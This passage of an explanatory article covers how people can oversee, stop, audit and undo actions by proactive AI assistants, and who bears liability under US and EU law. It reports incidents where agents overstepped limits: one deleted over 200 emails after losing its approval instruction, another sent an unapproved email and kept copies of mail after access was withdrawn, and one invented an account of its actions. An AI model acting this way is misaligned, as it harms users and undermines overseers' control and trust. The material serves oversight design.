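The arithmetic also assumes that errors that are hard for Ana to catch are as likely to reach her as obvious ones. But a convincing false bill could get past the selection for the same reason that it would convince her. An attacker who learned that the assistant asks only about payments above €50 would send a bill for €49, so the main risk would be in the 90 actions that no longer need approval.

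### Ways to ask less often

Risk tiers are the usual way to make such a selection. OpenAI describes its goal for coding agents as letting developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk ones explicit. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), a consultancy's article, sorts actions by what is at stake and whether they can be reversed. With examples for Ana, the result looks like this:

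| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Act and offer undo (archive a newsletter) | Put it in a digest to read later (rearrange next week's calendar) |
| Irreversible | Let a fixed rule decide (pay €2 for parking) | Ask her now (pay a new account) |

This keeps Ana's attention for the cases where it can prevent the most harm. However, somebody has to assign the tiers in advance, and a short email can seem low-stakes even if it contains her address or accepts a job offer. Small actions also add up, since forty parking payments of €2 cost almost as much as one electricity bill. A total limit for each tier would cap the spending, but it wouldn't prevent forty small disclosures to forty companies.

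Batching collects requests and presents them together, perhaps at breakfast. Ana then has to think about her household affairs only once, and she can see when two requests concern the same bill. But a list of eight items makes an "approve all" button tempting, and one false bill among seven genuine ones may get less attention than it would alone. The gate should tie each approval to its own payment even when Ana gives them together. Batching works well for routine bills but not for urgent matters such as a cancelled flight, which can't wait for the list.

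With delayed execution, the assistant announces a payment and makes it a few hours later unless Ana objects. She usually doesn't have to reply, and she has time to notice a mistake. But the assistant treats her silence as approval, when she may be asleep or ill, or may have lost her phone. The delay is useful for payments that her standing permission already covers, such as the March bill she had disputed by phone. It shouldn't give the assistant new authority, so it is the wrong remedy for February's unfamiliar account. A delay can also make an action too late to help.

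Many developers would prefer an agent that asks the user about everything at first and asks less as it proves reliable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. So even a very capable assistant can start by asking the user to approve every payment.

Users tend to loosen control as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Anthropic calls this a steady accumulation of trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Their trust may be justified, but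 the figures would be much the same if people had grown tired of checking.

A record of approvals is weaker evidence of the assistant's reliability than it seems, because it includes requests that Ana approved without reading. If she properly checks *n* payments and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To confirm the earlier limit of one error in 40, she would need to check 120 payments and find no errors. With monthly electricity bills, that would take ten years, or fifty if she read only one request in five.

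She could get there sooner by pooling many users' records, but the average user may not share a bill with a flatmate. Changing the model would make the record less reliable, and a patient fraudster could send several small, correct bills before the false one.

An agent's good record on easy cases may not carry over to harder ones. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to her post, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation. In the process it lost the instruction to wait and began deleting mail. The test had shown only that the agent would follow the instruction while it was still in that record.

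## Watching, stopping and undoing what the agent does

According to Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, Summer Yue noticed that her agent was deleting her mail but could not stop it remotely. She had to get to the computer it was running on. The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

Control over an agent covers at least five different powers. Yue could see what the agent was doing, but she couldn't interrupt it from where she was. Stopping it didn't restore the deleted emails, take away its access to her mailbox or erase what it had stored about her messages.

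| Power | What it requires | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what happened | A record that the agent can't alter | The task carries on |
| Interrupting a running task | A stop signal that reaches every program working on the task | Completed steps stay completed |
| Undoing a finished task | A copy of the earlier state, or someone willing to reverse the action | The agent can do the same thing tomorrow |
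| Withdrawing access | Services that refuse the agent's credentials from then on | The agent's copies of the data remain |
| Deleting what the agent learned | A list of every place that holds the data or conclusions drawn from it | Other people keep whatever the agent sent them |

These powers often belong to different companies. Ana's bank can shut the assistant out of her account, but only the assistant's provider can delete the statements it has already copied. Even a single product may need separate controls for them. The *Settings* page for Dex, an assistant that connects to a user's apps, has separate controls for proactive suggestions, for memory, and for permanently deleting everything the assistant remembers, so turning off suggestions doesn't delete anything.

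### A record of an action nobody requested

In March the assistant paid an electricity bill that Ana had disputed by phone a few hours earlier. At breakfast she sees that €91 has left her account. If she had requested the payment, her bank statement would tell her enough, because she would know the rest herself. Since she didn't, the record also has to explain why there was a payment at all. A useful one might look like this:

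| Entry | For the March bill | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An email from the electricity company, which the assistant opened at 2:55 a.m. | Mail service |
| Evidence used | The bill, a year of payments, the current balance | Log of everything the assistant opened |
| Inferred goal | Ana wants this bill paid tonight (probability 0.98) | The assistant |
| Permission relied on | Electricity rule: up to €120, once a month, until 30 June | Permission ledger |
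| Action | Transfer of €91.00 to the confirmed account at 3:02 a.m. | Action gate |
| Result | Payment accepted, with a reference number | Bank |

With this record, Ana can find out what went wrong. The assistant had read nothing about the dispute, and lowering her €120 limit wouldn't have helped. If the evidence had included an email confirming the dispute, the same payment would suggest that the assistant had misread or ignored the email. An empty permission entry would mean that the gate had failed.

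The record should also include what the assistant read without acting on it, because some complaints, such as the one about Muse and the bank balances, are about what an agent has read. Ana won't read a log that long, but she needs to be able to look up a single action in it.

Only one of the six entries comes from the assistant, because its account of its own reasons is weak evidence. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a plausible answer from the text it has at that moment, which may no longer include the real cause. Muse invented an explanation of how it had seen a columnist's private messages. In the OpenClaw experiments, false claims from background reading could reappear without their source, so even an agent that reported everything it had could give the wrong reason.

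An independent record shows that the assistant opened the bill before it paid, but not that the bill led it to pay. If the provider has kept everything the model received, its engineers can rerun the decision several times with only the bill removed. If the assistant still pays, something else prompted the payment. This test gives better evidence than asking the model why it paid, but the provider has to keep copies of Ana's private mail to run it.

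The assistant also mustn't be able to change earlier log entries. If the log is stored among files the assistant can edit, it could overwrite the log by mistake or because it followed planted instructions. The log should therefore be kept where the assistant can only add entries, and the gate and the bank should write their own entries to it directly.

### Stopping halfway

OpenAI tells users that they can review a dot's work, change its direction and pause it at any time. A dot runs on OpenAI's computers, so unlike Yue, users shouldn't have to reach a particular machine to pause it.

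A stop button should act on the software that runs the model, not on the model itself. If a user types "stop" into a chat, the message may have to wait for the current step to finish. The model then has to interpret it, and may decide that the user meant only the last step. A control outside the model can cancel running tools and block new ones, however the model interprets the situation.

Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. Suppose the assistant is moving Ana to a different flight. If she stops it after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, she has no flight. The assistant could avoid this by reserving the new seat first. The stop screen should also show her which steps it has completed.

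Zhou and Zhang point out that when an acknowledgement fails, the sender may not know whether the message arrived, and that trying again may repeat the operation. If the connection drops just after the assistant sends a payment, Ana may press stop, see no confirmation, start the task again later and so pay the bill twice. Payment systems can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank recognizes the second request as a repeat.

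### What still works after 12:05

Annoyed about the March bill, Ana withdraws the assistant's access to her bank and her mail at 12:05. Suppose it was in the middle of some other work:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The bank's authorization server issues the assistant a token that lasts an hour |
| 12:02 | A billing agent that is helping the assistant exchanges this token for its own, which also lasts an hour |
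| 12:03 | The assistant schedules an email with Ana's mail service for 12:30 |
| 12:05 | Ana withdraws access, and the server stops issuing tokens to the assistant |
| 12:20 | The assistant requests a payment, and the bank's payment service accepts it |
| 12:30 | The mail service sends the scheduled email |
| 13:00 | The assistant's token expires |
| 13:02 | The billing agent's token expires |
| Next week | The assistant can still search the bank statements it copied that morning |

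The payment at 12:20 goes through because the payment service checks the token without contacting the issuer, and the signature and expiry time are both valid. Many services work this way because it is fast and doesn't depend on another server. But the token doesn't change when Ana withdraws her permission, so a service that never checks with the issuer can't detect the withdrawal.

The other entries on the list need no token from the assistant after 12:05. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problems in general terms. They write that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that engaged it has changed its plan, and that a stored result can remain after access to its source is lost. The token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues leaves it to each implementation whether cancelling one token also cancels the tokens that other agents obtained with it.

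**Shorter token lifetimes** are the simplest remedy. If Ana is equally likely to withdraw access at any moment, a one-hour token keeps working for 30 minutes afterward on average, and 60 at worst. A five-minute token cuts the average to two and a half minutes, but an assistant that works around the clock then needs 288 tokens a day instead of 24, and software can still make many payments in five minutes.

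**Live checks** close most of the remaining gap. Before each payment, the payment service checks with the authorization server that the token is still active. Every payment then waits for the response, and if the server is down, the bank must either refuse every payment or accept tokens it can't check. If the service caches each response for a minute to save time, it may accept a withdrawn token for up to a minute. It seems sensible to use live checks for payments and rely on short-lived tokens for reading.

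**A version number** can stop queued jobs without anyone having to find them. Each job carries the version number that Ana's permission had when the assistant created the job, say 7. When she withdraws access, the ledger moves to version 8, and the action gate refuses any job that still carries a 7. This doesn't stop the email scheduled for 12:30, which passed the gate at 12:03 and is already with the mail service. The provider therefore also needs a list of everything the assistant has scheduled elsewhere, so that it can cancel those items before giving up the access needed to cancel them.

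Withdrawing access from helper agents is harder, especially when several people use the same one. Zhou and Zhang cite a system, VERA, that records who delegated to whom as a graph and can remove a single link. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission still leads to it. If Ana's flatmate has separately authorized the billing agent to see their joint account, the agent will still see it after Ana withdraws her permission. This is fair to the flatmate, but the screen where Ana withdraws access should show that the agent can still see the account, or she will think it no longer can.

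Website logins follow a different timeline. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a user approves a saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The website may keep the session open for weeks. Removing the saved password prevents a new login but may not end the current session, so Ana would also have to clear the cookies or use the website's option to sign out everywhere.

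A test that records only what the assistant does after 12:05 could miss all of this, because an assistant that still had access but had nothing to do until one o'clock would look just like one that had lost it. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to count the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as those that occur.

### Undoing what is already done

By withdrawing access, Ana may also have stopped the assistant from repairing its mistakes, since it needs a working token to move her emails back or cancel a booking. If she suspects that someone is steering the assistant, she should still cut it off first. The repairs then have to go through another route, such as the bank's own website or a recovery tool that the provider runs separately from the agent.

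Mistakes are easiest to undo before they affect anything outside the assistant. A draft, for example, affects nobody until someone sends it, so Ana can delete it.

An undo window works by delaying the action. Gmail, for example, holds a sent message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. That is enough for someone who spots a mistake just after pressing the button, but not for Ana if the agent acts at three in the morning while she is asleep. If she wakes at seven, the window has to last more than four hours. Starting the window when she first sees the notice would be better, though the action may then come too late to be useful.

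The assistant can reverse some actions exactly. For example, it can move archived emails back to the inbox, provided it recorded where each one came from. Reversal becomes less exact once other people have reacted to the action. If the assistant moves a meeting and undoes the change an hour later, the calendar looks the same as before, but colleagues may have rearranged their afternoons.

Otherwise, the only remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. Ana can return a purchase, but she may have to pay the postage. She can ask the electricity company to refund the €91, and it will probably agree or credit her next bill. A fraudster won't refund her, and her bank usually can't take back a completed transfer without the recipient's consent. In the euro area, however, she could normally reclaim an authorized direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason.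 A provider could therefore make some of its agent's mistakes far cheaper by changing how the agent pays.

No later action can fully compensate for a disclosure. Muse reportedly gave a buyer its user's home address, and no later message could make the buyer forget it. An apology can correct a false statement in an email, but the recipient has still read the original. Later action also can't fully compensate for files deleted without a backup or offers that lapsed while the assistant pursued another.

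Ding and colleagues suggest that routine, low-risk, reversible tasks may justify handing over almost all of the work. But whether a task is reversible in practice depends partly on whether the user notices it in time. Gmail can restore an archived email in a second, but Ana won't restore one she never learns existed. If a subscription comes with a 14-day right to cancel and she notices it on the fifteenth day, she has lost that right.

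### What happened with Instinct

In August 2026, two testers ran into different parts of this problem with Instinct, an invite-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. Users instruct it by text message or WhatsApp, and it can connect to their email, calendar, messaging apps, location and screen.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, connected her email to the AI assistant Instinct, which sent an email in her name without asking. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her public post, in which she called the email "innocuous" and Instinct "a little naughty." She then cut off its access to her mailbox, explaining that each successful action earns a little more trust, but one unauthorized action can erase all of it.

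Her description fits either an agent that started a task on its own or one that went a step too far with a task she had given it. In either case the email was harmless and she found out about it quickly, so seeing what the agent had done and withdrawing its access both worked, although neither could unsend the message.

Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, Instinct sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked why, it replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

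According to the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page, which dates both incidents to 21 August, the Google connection was off and the last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection. So Vo's withdrawal of access seems to have worked on Google's side, and the summary seems to have come from copies that Instinct already had, as in the last line of Ana's timeline. The AI Downside's introduction goes further than this evidence when it says that Instinct "kept reading a user's inbox" after she thought she had cut it off. The date of the newest email is better evidence than the bot's reply, which happened to agree with it but was only a language model's account of its own behaviour.

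A third tester, Peter Yang, said that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until its developers added a deletion tool after public complaints.

The company later told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was taking early users' security concerns seriously. According to the AI Incident Database, the company had also made changes to prevent some actions. This is a fairly vague answer to Stanton's complaint and doesn't address Vo's, which was about stored data rather than an action.

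Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, is more specific. Users can withdraw access to their Google data in the settings or by telling the agent, but to remove what Instinct has already collected, they must request deletion or delete their account. Someone who only disconnects, as Vo did, should therefore expect Instinct to keep its copies.

Telling the agent to give up its access is convenient, but it works only if the agent follows the instruction. A user who no longer trusts the agent should remove the connection in their Google account, because that doesn't depend on the agent.

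These accounts come from a few testers of an early product, mostly through the testers' own posts, so we can't tell from them how often Instinct acts without approval. They are useful even if such incidents are rare, because Vo did what most people would do to stop an assistant from using their mail, and this had no effect on the mail the assistant already held.

### Deleting what the agent learned

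Even a provider that wants to delete Ana's data has to find it first. The electricity bill may exist as a copied email, an entry in a search index, a note about her monthly spending and a line in the activity record. The assistant may also have concluded from it that she was away in August, and deleting the email won't delete that conclusion. In the MemoryDojo experiments, records of actions based on a false memory could remain after the original entry was gone.

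OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a similar list. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove information completely, users have to look for it in the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. If they leave it in any of these, the assistant may well learn it again. Deletion can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

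*Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail* (Jackson, 2026) warns that Google keeps chats with its assistant Gemini for 72 hours even when the user has turned off the activity history. If a human reviewer has already taken a chat for inspection, Google can keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it, though it is no longer linked to the user's account.

Training also makes deletion harder, because a trained model doesn't store Ana's emails as separate items that someone could remove. Instinct lets users opt out of having their data train its models, but only from then on. It may continue to use models already trained on their data, and it may still train on information flagged for safety review. The AI Downside warns that Instinct's terms claim a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence over users' material, including for training, but the company's policy rules out training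 on data from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. If the company keeps to that, it stored Vo's emails but didn't train its models on them.

Deleting everything can also work against the user. If Ana erases everything on the day she discovers the March payment, she also erases the evidence of why the assistant made it. Dex warns that deleting all memories can't be undone, and the same is true of an activity record. As a compromise, the record could hold a reference to each email and a digital fingerprint of it, but not the text. As long as Ana keeps the email in her own mailbox, anyone she shows it to can use the fingerprint to confirm that the assistant read that email. The provider can delete its copies of the emails, and the record too once the time for disputing a payment has passed.

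### How often people step in

Most of these powers depend on somebody noticing a problem. The best evidence of how people supervise agents in ordinary use comes from the Anthropic study in which users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. According to Resilient Cyber, the study covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and through the company's developer interface. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that they did so in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

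The rate at which users step in nearly doubled with experience. The Decoder's summary that experienced users don't step in much more often is also defensible, because even they let about ten turns in eleven run to the end.

One explanation is that people replace one kind of supervision with another. A beginner who has to approve each command can stop the agent by refusing, and seldom needs to interrupt. Someone who has turned off approval requests can only step in while the agent is working. The increase in interruptions could therefore come from the change in settings, without anyone watching more closely. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that because Claude Code requires manual approval by default, some of the shift away from manual approval may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences.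 Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, and people who had problems may have given up before they counted as experienced.

An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments. A user may interrupt to prevent a disaster or to add a detail they forgot. To judge how well users supervise the agent, researchers would need to know how many uninterrupted turns contained mistakes the user would have wanted to stop.

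Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. According to The Decoder, the company cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But an agent that fails half the time on a task needs supervision, at least where failures have serious consequences. The estimate is a reason to give agents longer tasks, but it is little help in deciding how closely to watch them.

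We can learn even less from the study about an agent that works while its user sleeps. According to JC AI Wiki, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a programmer could easily watch it. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These are closer to what a proactive agent does, because people are more likely to leave the room during them, but they are too rare to affect the median.

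When Ana's assistant pays a bill at three in the morning, she will almost certainly not interrupt it, however experienced she is. She can't step in until she wakes up and looks at her phone. The provider therefore has to either hold overnight actions until then or make sure she can still reverse them.

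## Who is responsible for an action nobody requested

In April, Ana's assistant pays €94 meant for her electricity company to the gas company that supplied her old flat. Her rule named only the electricity company's account, so the action gate should have stopped the payment, but it failed. Ana still owes the electricity company €94. She can ask the gas company to return the money, since she owed it nothing, but a fraudster would have kept it.

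The assistant can't bear the loss because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. That leaves Ana, her bank and the assistant's provider. Contract law determines what Ana has agreed to buy, and payment law determines who bears the loss when money leaves her account wrongly. Neither was written for a program that starts payments on its own.

### When an agent's contract binds its user

Most US states settled long ago whether software can form a contract without a person knowing. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (West Virginia Legislature, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*). An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the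 Act, and a federal law on electronic signatures also applies.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't require a person to request each transaction. Its official commentary gives the example of a person's computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain inventory information. The order counts as that person's act. The commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool, and the intention needed for a contract comes from how people program and use it.

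That explanation fits the inventory computer better than Ana's assistant, because a business that programs its own reordering has decided what to buy and when. Suppose the assistant finds a cheaper electricity supplier at three in the morning and signs a twelve-month contract. Ana didn't program it and had no plan to switch, so any intention would have to come from her turning the assistant on and giving it permissions. The commentary says that programs might come to act autonomously, and leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Section 14 therefore answers the objection that nobody reviewed the contract, but it doesn't establish that Ana agreed to it.

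With a human agent, a court would look at two kinds of authority. Actual authority depends on what the principal, the person being represented, has told the agent. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other party to believe. If a shop owner privately forbids the manager to order more than $500 of stock, a supplier who doesn't know this can usually enforce a $700 order, because shop managers normally order stock.

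US agency law generally regards a computer program as an instrument of its user, so courts could apply these ideas to Ana's assistant only by analogy. If she had let it compare prices but not switch suppliers, it had no actual authority to sign. Its apparent authority would depend on what the new supplier saw. If the assistant used Ana's own login, the supplier had good reason to think it was dealing with Ana. If it presented a delegation token limited to reading prices, the supplier could have known that it had no authority to sign, so the token could protect Ana legally as well as technically.

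In the EU, Ana may not need to win that argument, because consumers can usually withdraw from an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason.

### When a US payment counts as unauthorized

Regulation E protects US consumers when someone takes money electronically from their bank accounts. Under the text published on eCFR, a transfer is unauthorized if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the means of access, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that they are no longer allowed. The official commentary applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer permitted, and makes the consumer fully liable.

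In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's version of the regulation, *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats any card, code or other means of access to an account as an "access device". That would cover Ana's password and probably a token too. The section defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, which doesn't obviously include software.

Suppose Ana's account were in the US and the assistant sent $94 to the wrong company. If the assistant is her tool, Ana started the transfer herself, so it wasn't unauthorized. If the provider started it, Ana had given the provider access, so the exception applies. Either way, she probably bears the loss, even though the payment broke her rule.

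Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise concludes that such a transfer is presumed authorized even if the agent does something the consumer didn't intend. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns more cautiously that the usual limits on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved". The association represents banks, which benefit if the limits don't apply, but it points out here a gap in the protection of those banks' customers.

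The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's limits on consumer liability are generous when a thief is involved. According to Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a consumer loses at most $50 if she reports a stolen card within two business days of learning it was stolen, and at most $500 if she reports it later. Her liability is unlimited for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, if the bank establishes that earlier notice would have prevented them.

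According to the CFPB's commentary, carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if Ana wrote her PIN on her card. If a thief took $840 with that card and she reported it promptly, she would lose no more than $50. But if she gave the PIN to an assistant that sent $840 to the wrong company, she could lose all of it. The exception makes some sense when she gives the PIN to a relative, whom she knows and can ask to repay her, but less when she gives it to software whose decisions she can't inspect.

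The rule about telling the bank also matters for the timeline in the previous section, where Ana withdrew access at 12:05 and the bank still accepted a payment at 12:20. She withdrew access through the bank's own authorization server, so she could argue that the bank had notice and must bear the loss. If she had only pressed "disconnect" in the assistant's app, the bank might never have known.

Regulation E recognizes one kind of standing permission, the "preauthorized" transfer, which the consumer authorizes in advance to recur at roughly regular intervals. Ana's monthly electricity rule resembles this, but permission to buy a seat after a cancelled flight does not.

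Credit cards follow different rules. Goodwin explains that even apparent authority makes a credit card payment authorized, which could cover an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the consumer can dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The card networks also promise cardholders more protection than the law requires, funded by fees on merchants. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may choose newer payment systems, some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the same protection. An assistant's choice of payment method may therefore determine what rights its user has if the payment goes wrong.

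### The same payment under EU rules

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The directive has no equivalent of the US exception for someone to whom the payer gave access, so a court would have to decide whether the assistant's action counted as Ana's consent, probably using national law on representation.

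For the €94 payment, Ana would argue that she consented only to payments to her electricity company. Her argument would be strong if the bank had recorded that limit, but much weaker if only the provider knew about it and the bank had received a token for "payments" in general.

If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day after Ana reports it. She must report it without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank can't prove that she authorized the payment merely by showing that someone used her credentials. But she bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent in protecting them, and a bank might argue that giving an assistant her password was grossly negligent. However, if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently.

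If the payment was authorized, Ana will rarely be able to blame the bank for sending it to the wrong company, because a bank that pays the account number it receives has carried out the order correctly under the directive. It only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer. But there would be no mismatch if the assistant entered the gas company's correct name and number, and any warning would go to the assistant while Ana slept.

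| What happened | US rules for bank accounts | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used Ana's stolen card, and she reported it promptly | Bank, apart from at most $50 | Bank, apart from at most €50, unless she was grossly negligent |
| The assistant paid the wrong company | Probably Ana | Depends on whether its action counts as her consent |
| The assistant paid after Ana told the bank to refuse it | Bank | Bank |

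The directive also covers licensed companies that start payments from accounts at other banks. If such a payment is unauthorized, the user's bank refunds it first and can then recover the money from the company if the company was responsible. This would suit Ana, who would deal only with her bank. But the directive defines these services as starting a payment "at the request of" the user. A standing permission might count as a request, but a payment the assistant decided on by itself fits the definition poorly. The EU has agreed on new payment rules to replace the directive, but they don't apply yet.

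Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) states that there is no legally recognized framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. The signed payment mandates described earlier could show what a user authorized, but the legal consequences of an agent exceeding them remain unsettled.

### Consent to use data is not consent to pay

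The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the assistant reads Ana's mail, before any payment is made. If the provider relies on her consent, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the provider must be able to prove she gave it. A single button for "help me with everything" would probably not be specific enough. The provider may have another legal basis, for instance if it needs the data to supply the service she signed up for. For health data, it will usually need her explicit consent.

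Permission to make a payment doesn't make everything else an assistant does lawful. An assistant can make an authorized payment and still break data-protection law by keeping a record of when someone's flat was empty.

Ana can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the provider must delete the data it held on the basis of her consent unless it has another legal ground to keep it. Under these rules, disconnecting her mailbox would not give the provider permission to keep using emails it had already copied.

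The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, which may cover Ana's handling of her sister's messages, but the exemption doesn't extend to a company that supplies the means of processing them. The provider therefore needs its own legal basis for processing the sister's data, and Ana's consent can't serve as one.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

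Signing Ana up with a new electricity supplier clearly has legal effects. But Article 22 was written with cases like automatic loan refusals in mind, where an organization decides something about a person. Ana's assistant instead decides something on her behalf, and it is unclear whether a court would treat both the same way. She would still benefit from a right to have someone at the provider review the switch. The article applies more naturally if the bank's software freezes her account because it detected an agent logging in at night.

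### When the AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems to offer a remedy. It requires providers to design certain systems so that people can understand them well enough to monitor them, override their output and stop them. It also requires measures to make overseers aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency that the experiment with Claude Code's approval prompts demonstrated.

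However, this duty covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Paying household bills isn't on the list. If Ana's employer used a proactive agent to rank job applicants, that use would probably be high-risk, and the employer would have to assign competent people to oversee it. Ana has no such duty at home, because the Act's obligations for users of AI systems don't cover personal, non-professional use.

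The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Since August 2026, a separate duty has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If Ana's assistant emails her landlord, the landlord should be able to tell that the sender is an AI. The duty protects people, not websites, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant must identify itself when it logs in to an online shop.

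### Amazon's case against Perplexity

That question came up in a dispute over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant send a label identifying it as an agent, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

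In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarizes the court's view that an agent's access to an account may be illegal once the website prohibits it, even with the user's permission.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for three judges, held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, whereas the assistant is a tool. Comet runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back, but Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. On these facts, the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help.

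Smith also stressed that this is primarily a criminal law, so courts should resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out. The August ruling therefore stands, but it covered only the temporary ban, and the case went back to the district court.

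The judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't have to decide whether its access was authorized. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's permission always overrides a website's objection. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They described the dispute over the missing label but didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself.

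Smith relied on the fact that Comet needs direction from the user, and left open whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains access. If a proactive agent visits Amazon at night because it has decided that Ana needs a new kettle, she has not directed that visit. Muse and dots also run on cloud computers operated by their providers, so the provider's machine may contact Amazon directly. The ruling therefore supports proactive agents less strongly than a browser assistant that someone has just told to buy a kettle.

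Banks are having a similar argument. Miriam Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports that Schwab is blocking unauthorized agents and that JPMorgan Chase's head, Jamie Dimon, refuses to let in outside agents the bank hasn't vetted. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that users had shared their data willingly and that the agents' visits were not cyberattacks. Both sides can be right, because Ana can willingly share her password without obliging her bank to accept a program that uses it.

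### The case for making the user pay

The user chose the assistant, benefits from it and decides what it may do. A shop or bank can't know what she wanted, so it must be able to rely on what her assistant does. If users could cancel any payment by saying they hadn't wanted it, few businesses would deal with agents. Making users pay also encourages them to set narrow permissions.

This argument works well for the disputed March bill, because the payment was within Ana's rule and only she knew why it was wrong. It works badly for the April payment, because the system ignored the narrow rule she had set.

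### The case for making the provider pay

The provider designs the parts of the system that determine when the assistant starts a task and which actions it may take, so the provider can do the most to prevent mistakes. When nobody requested an action, the provider's software also chose the goal, which makes it harder to blame the user's instructions.

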